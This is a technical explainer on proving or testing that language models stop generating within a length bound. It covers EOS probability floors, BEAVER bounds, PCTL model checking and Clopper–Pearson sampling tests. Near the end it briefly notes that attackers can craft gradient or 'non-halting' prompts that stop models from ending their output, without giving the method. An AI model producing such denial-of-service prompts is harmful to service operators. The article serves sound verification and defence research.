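Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that most common decoding rules can fail in this way. They start by showing that plain sampling ends with probability one if the network's final state vector always stays within fixed limits. The logits then stay within limits too, so EOS has at least some probability ξ > 0 at every step. The chance of passing t steps is therefore at most (1 − ξ)ᵗ, which shrinks to zero as t grows. Bounded activation functions such as tanh keep the state within limits, and so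 do the normalization layers in transformers.

The researchers then built a recurrent network that meets this condition but always gives EOS a negative logit and every other token a positive one, so EOS is always the least likely token. Greedy decoding, beam search, top-k sampling (which draws from the k most likely tokens) and nucleus sampling (which draws from the smallest set of likely tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold) exclude the least likely tokens first. If they exclude at least one token at every step, they never choose EOS and run forever on this network. Plain sampling, which excludes no tokens, still ends with probability one.

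Trained networks show similar behavior. Welleck and colleagues trained recurrent networks on Wikipedia text, had them continue ten-token openings, and counted the outputs that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the longest training sequence. Under greedy decoding, 12.35 percent of outputs from a simple tanh network and 1.53 percent from an LSTM reached that length. None did under plain sampling. For a fine-tuned GPT-2, the limit was 500 tokens, and 37.91 percent of greedy outputs reached it. Some of these outputs might have ended after the limit, but several of the long outputs printed in the paper keep repeating one phrase.

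The simplest repair is to add EOS to the permitted tokens at every step. Top-k and nucleus sampling then end with probability one if the state stays bounded, but this guarantee barely limits length. If the logits can lie anywhere between −10 and 10 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the smallest possible EOS probability is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the proof only shows that the average output is at most about 24 trillion tokens. The repair also doesn't help greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

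### A minimum probability for EOS

To get a bound with a number in it, Welleck and colleagues changed the last layer of the model. An ordinary model computes the EOS probability with the same softmax as all the others. In their self-terminating model, the network computes a separate number sₜ at each step, which must lie between 0 and 1 − ε, where ε is a small constant that the developer chooses. Counting steps from 1, the EOS probability is

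p₁ = 1 − s₁

pₜ = 1 − sₜ · (1 − pₜ₋₁)

and the other tokens share the rest through a softmax. Substituting each line into the next gives

pₜ = 1 − s₁ · s₂ · … · sₜ

No factor can exceed 1 − ε, so

pₜ ≥ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ

This floor rises toward 1 as the output gets longer, whatever the input and the weights. Once the EOS probability is above one half, no other token can match it and greedy decoding has to pick EOS. This happens as soon as (1 − ε)ᵗ < 1/2, or

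t > ln 2 / (−ln(1 − ε))

For ε = 0.001, the right-hand side is 692.8. Greedy decoding therefore stops by step 693, which proves the length specification with K = 692 for every input. The proof needs no solver and holds even against an attacker who knows the weights. Beam search needs at most one more step for each partial output it keeps.

Under plain sampling, an output passes n steps only if the decoder fails to pick EOS at each of them. The chance of this at step t is at most (1 − ε)ᵗ, and multiplying the limits for all n steps gives

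P(no EOS in the first n steps) ≤ (1 − ε)^(1 + 2 + … + n) = (1 − ε)^(n(n + 1)/2)

With ε = 0.001 and n = 100, the exponent is 5,050, so the chance of passing 100 steps is at most about 0.64 percent.

This calculation doesn't directly apply to top-k or nucleus sampling, which can exclude EOS while its probability is low. From step 693 on, however, EOS is the most likely token, so both methods keep it and select it more than half the time. After the ten steps from 693 to 702, the chance that the output is still going is less than 0.1 percent.

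The guarantee depends on calculating the floor accurately. In BF16, the largest number below 1 is about 0.996, so 0.999 rounds to 1 and the floor becomes zero at every step. Software that runs the model in BF16 has to compute the floor in a more precise format. The guarantee also fails if a later processing step lowers the EOS probability, for example by forbidding EOS before a minimum length.

### Letting the probability fall again

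In the self-terminating model, the EOS probability can never decrease, but modeling ordinary text requires it to. *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model* (Choi, Cho and Lee, 2022) gives the example of "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl." EOS should be fairly likely after "boy", since the sentence may be complete, but very unlikely if a comma follows.

Choi and colleagues keep the floor but let the probability move freely above it:

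pₜ = (1 − sₜ) · (1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ) + sₜ

Here sₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes at step t. The EOS probability is near the floor when sₜ is near 0 and near 1 when sₜ is near 1, and it no longer depends on earlier values of s. The floor is unchanged, so the limits of 693 steps for greedy decoding and 0.6 percent for plain sampling still hold when ε = 0.001.

### What the floor costs

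Both groups measured the effect on perplexity, a standard score for how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Welleck and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with ε = 0.0025, which forces greedy decoding to stop by step 277. Every output then ended within the 500-token limit, but perplexity rose sharply, from 20.92 to 27.25.

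Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with smaller values of ε. The table adds the step at which the floor forces greedy decoding to stop. The last column gives the share of the non-monotonic model's greedy outputs that were longer than 1,000 tokens.

| ε | Must stop by step | Perplexity, original self-terminating model | Perplexity, non-monotonic model | Passed 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
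| No floor | No bound | 20.72 | 20.72 | 27% |
| 0.0005 | 1,386 | 21.80 | 21.63 | 7% |
| 0.0001 | 6,932 | 21.21 | 20.86 | 22% |
| 0.00005 | 13,863 | 21.19 | 20.76 | 24% |
| 0.00001 | 69,315 | 21.16 | 20.69 | 23% |

The theorem is correct, but it has little practical effect at the settings that preserve quality. The non-monotonic model matches ordinary GPT-2 only at the smallest ε, where the greedy bound is 69,315 steps and the drop in long outputs, from 27 to 23 percent, is well within the variation between training runs. GPT-2 can handle only 1,024 tokens, so even the strictest setting in the table doesn't prove that the model stops within its context window.

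The same small ε is more useful under plain sampling, because the chances of stopping accumulate over the steps. With ε = 0.00001, the probability of continuing past 1,000 steps is at most about 0.7 percent.

The trade-off is much worse for models that write long answers. Suppose a model samples its tokens and needs up to 10,000 of them, and the floor may cut off at most about 1 percent of such answers. Then ε can be no larger than about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the greedy bound is about 3.5 billion steps. A floor that stayed near zero for a long time and then rose steeply would give a tighter bound, but the steepest possible version is a fixed cutoff. The floor's one advantage over a cutoff is that a model trained with the floor can learn to finish before the floor takes effect.

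Widely used models do not appear to have adopted either version. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) prints part of a response from NVIDIA-Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 that ran to its limit of about 20,000 tokens. Early in the response, the model generated a statement that it should ask the user for clarification, then generated 19,498 more tokens of analysis. Under greedy decoding, any floor with ε above about 0.000035 would have ended the response sooner.

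*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that about 6 percent of responses from Gemma-4-12B used up an 8,000-token budget without ending, compared with below 1 percent for two larger models. The paper attributes these failures to an experimental prompting method that the models had not been trained on, although a smaller model, Qwen-3.5-4B, also failed to end some responses when the method wasn't used.

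Newer work on constrained decoding guarantees the form of the text as well as its length. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) uses a finite automaton to describe which texts of n tokens are acceptable. At each step, the decoder multiplies the model's probability for a token by an estimate of the chance that the text will end acceptably. At the last step this estimate is exactly 1 or 0, so the decoder cannot return an unacceptable text, however poor the earlier estimates were, assuming that at least one token has a positive weight at every step. Unlike a cutoff, this method could guarantee a complete record or a closed bracket within a set length, but it does not guarantee that the content is correct.

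### Limits on the probability for one prompt

If the decoder samples and nobody wants to change it, the available claim is that an output of more than K tokens is unlikely. *BEAVER*, published in December 2025, computes limits on such probabilities for one prompt. (With greedy decoding there is nothing to compute, since running the prompt once gives the answer.)

The method starts from the empty output, which has probability 1. At each pass it takes the most probable unfinished prefix, runs the model to get next-token probabilities, and adds the extended prefixes to its list. The lower limit on the probability of satisfying the constraint is the total probability of the finished outputs that satisfy it. The upper limit is 1 minus the total probability of everything known to violate it. Unfinished prefixes could still satisfy or violate the constraint, so the true probability lies between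 the two limits whenever the search stops.

The original version of BEAVER requires that a program can check the constraint on any finite sequence of tokens. It also requires the constraint to be prefix-closed, meaning that if a text satisfies it, every beginning of that text does too. "At most K tokens" meets both conditions, because a program can count tokens and a beginning is never longer than the whole text. A later revision drops the prefix-closed requirement and accepts any deterministic check of finished outputs.

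A length bound doesn't need BEAVER's assumption that generation ends with probability one, because K + 1 steps are enough to tell whether an output is longer than K tokens. But BEAVER caps response length in its experiments and counts a capped response as complete. For a length claim, the cap has to be above K and a response that reaches it has to count as a violation, because otherwise the result would only confirm that the cap works.

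The following table applies the method to the claim that an invented model with the tokens a, b and EOS outputs at most two tokens. After an expanded prefix of two tokens, any next token other than EOS breaks the bound.

| Prefix expanded | Its probability | EOS probability after it | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| a | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.78 | 1 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.79 | 1 |
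| a a | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.862 | 0.992 |
| b a | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.882 | 0.932 |

After five passes, the probability that the model's output stays within the bound is between 88.2 and 93.2 percent. The 5-point gap is the total probability of the unexpanded prefixes "a b" and "b b".

Length is an awkward constraint for BEAVER because the upper limit stays at 1 until the search reaches prefixes of K tokens. When the constraint forbids certain shell commands, BEAVER can discard a whole branch as soon as a forbidden command appears. With a length bound, it can only detect a violation at step K + 1, so it cannot discard any branch before then.

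BEAVER stops searching when every unfinished prefix has a probability below a set tolerance, and its revision proves that expanding the most probable prefix first achieves this in the fewest passes. But a prefix's probability shrinks quickly as it gets longer. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at every step, all prefixes fall below a tolerance of 0.001 after 66 tokens. For a model whose answers are never shorter than that, the search would end with a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 1, which are sound but give no information.

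The revision tests BEAVER on five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, far larger than the verifiers that bound a network's internal values can handle. However, responses had at most 16 or 32 tokens. When allowed 2,500 passes, BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt. For Qwen3-4B and a constraint against toxic text, the lower and upper limits averaged 68.4 and 90.8 percent, so more than a fifth of the probability remained unresolved even for such short outputs. To save memory, BEAVER drops unlikely tokens at each step but adds their probability to the upper limit, so the result stays sound.

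The limits apply to one prompt and to plain sampling from the unmodified probabilities. They require access to those probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) also search the tree of possible outputs, but they start with branches that are likely to be harmful, judging by the model's internal values. This gives a sound lower bound on the probability of a harmful output, even when that probability is very small. A similar search for overlong outputs could refute the claim that they are rarer than one in a million, but could not prove it.

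### Model checking with only the likely tokens

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, from September 2025, describes a tool that turns the outputs for one prompt into a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. Each state is a partial text. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is a formal language for questions such as how likely the chain is to reach a state with a given property. A standard program called Storm then calculates the answer.

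To keep the chain small, the tool follows only the most likely tokens at each step. It adds tokens from most to least likely until their total probability reaches a threshold α or it has k of them. All other tokens lead to a single end state, which the tool doesn't explore further.

The tool can leave most of the probability unexamined this way. In one set of tests, α was 0.8 and outputs had five tokens. If the retained tokens make up exactly 80 percent of the probability at each step, the retained outputs make up 0.8⁵, or 33 percent. For another test, with α = 0.6 and ten tokens, the same calculation gives 0.6 percent. The share can be even lower if the tool reaches k tokens before their combined probability reaches α.

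The paper calls its results exact, but they are exact only for the reduced chain, not for the model. In a test on Gemma-2B with two-token outputs, the probability of reaching a text with male terms was 0.005 when the tool could keep up to 32,000 tokens per step and 0.004 when it could keep only nine. The nine-token limit therefore left out about a fifth of the probability, although rounding makes this imprecise.

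For a length claim, the total probability of retained outputs that reach EOS within K + 1 steps is a sound lower limit on the probability of keeping to the bound. Everything in the end state must count as a possible violation because those texts might continue for any length, so finding no overlong output in the reduced chain does not by itself prove that the bound holds. BEAVER handles this better because its upper limit includes the probability of the discarded tokens, so the gap between its limits shows how much probability is unaccounted for.

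The method is also practical only for short outputs. For five-token outputs from Mistral-7B, the chain had about 255,000 states, and building and checking it took more than 13 hours.

### Testing at random

Random sampling can support a statistical claim about a model of any size. Suppose that overlong outputs occur at a rate p. The chance that n independent trials contain none of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

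For p = 0.1 percent and n = 3,000, this probability is 4.97 percent. If the true rate were 0.1 percent or higher, fewer than 5 percent of such tests would therefore show no violation. A tester who sees none can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent.

With no overlong outputs in n trials, the limit is roughly 3/n, so claiming a rate below one in a million requires about three million trials. If one of the 3,000 outputs is too long, the limit rises to about 0.16 percent. Both limits come from the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method for estimating an unknown rate from a count. Nazeri and colleagues apply it to harmful outputs for a single prompt.

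For long outputs, sampling is usually more informative than exploring the tree. With K = 200, the 3,000 trials take at most 603,000 decoding steps, which a server can run in large batches. The trials require no access to the weights or probabilities and work with any decoding rule. If the tester uses the deployed system, the result also includes the effects of rounding.

The confidence level describes how reliable the procedure is over many uses. If many developers run this test on models with a rate of exactly 0.1 percent, about one in 20 will see no violation and wrongly conclude that the rate is lower. The tester also has to fix the number of trials in advance and count every violation, because stopping when the results look good or leaving out a test that failed makes the stated confidence too high.

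The trials must be independent draws from the distribution the claim is about. Sampling 3,000 outputs for one prompt supports a claim only about that prompt. A claim about a service's traffic needs 3,000 independently drawn requests. Running 30 requests 100 times each isn't enough, because a problem that affects 1 percent of requests would be absent from all 30 about three quarters of the time.

*BEAVER* combines the two approaches in its revised version. It computes sound limits for each of 300 randomly drawn prompts, then uses a Clopper–Pearson interval to estimate what share of prompts in the whole distribution are risky. For a length bound, this could give a statistical limit on the share of prompts that have more than a 10 percent chance of producing an overlong output. Only the step from the 300 prompts to the whole distribution would involve statistical error.

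A low average rate offers little protection against an attacker, who can choose the worst prompt and send it repeatedly. On the 2019 translation model, a tester who drew 3,000 inputs with all tokens replaced at random would have had a 99 percent chance of seeing no output longer than 100 tokens. The tester would then have correctly concluded that the rate was below 0.1 percent, even though one in ten gradient attacks succeeded. Chat models have the same weakness. *Non-Halting Queries* (2024) describes a simple recipe for prompts that keep them from picking EOS under greedy decoding (temperature zero).

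### The guarantees side by side

The first three rows require a change to the decoder or the model, and the others leave both unchanged.

| Method | What it guarantees | Inputs it covers | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-terminating model, greedy decoding | EOS by step 693 when ε = 0.001 | Every input | Accurate calculation of the floor, and no later change to the EOS probability |
| Self-terminating model, plain sampling | At most a 0.6% chance of passing 100 steps when ε = 0.001 | Every input | The same, with random draws from the whole vocabulary |
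| Top-k or nucleus sampling that always permits EOS | The output ends with probability one, with no useful limit on length | Every input | The network's state stays within fixed limits |
| *BEAVER* | Lower and upper limits on the probability of at most K tokens | One prompt | Access to all next-token probabilities, plain sampling, and a response cap above K |
| Bounded model checking | A lower limit on the probability of at most K tokens | One prompt | Access to the probabilities, with all discarded outputs counted as possible violations |
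| 3,000 random trials without a violation | A violation rate below 0.1%, with 95% confidence | Inputs drawn from the tested distribution, on average | Independent trials, a number fixed in advance, and no change to the system or its inputs |
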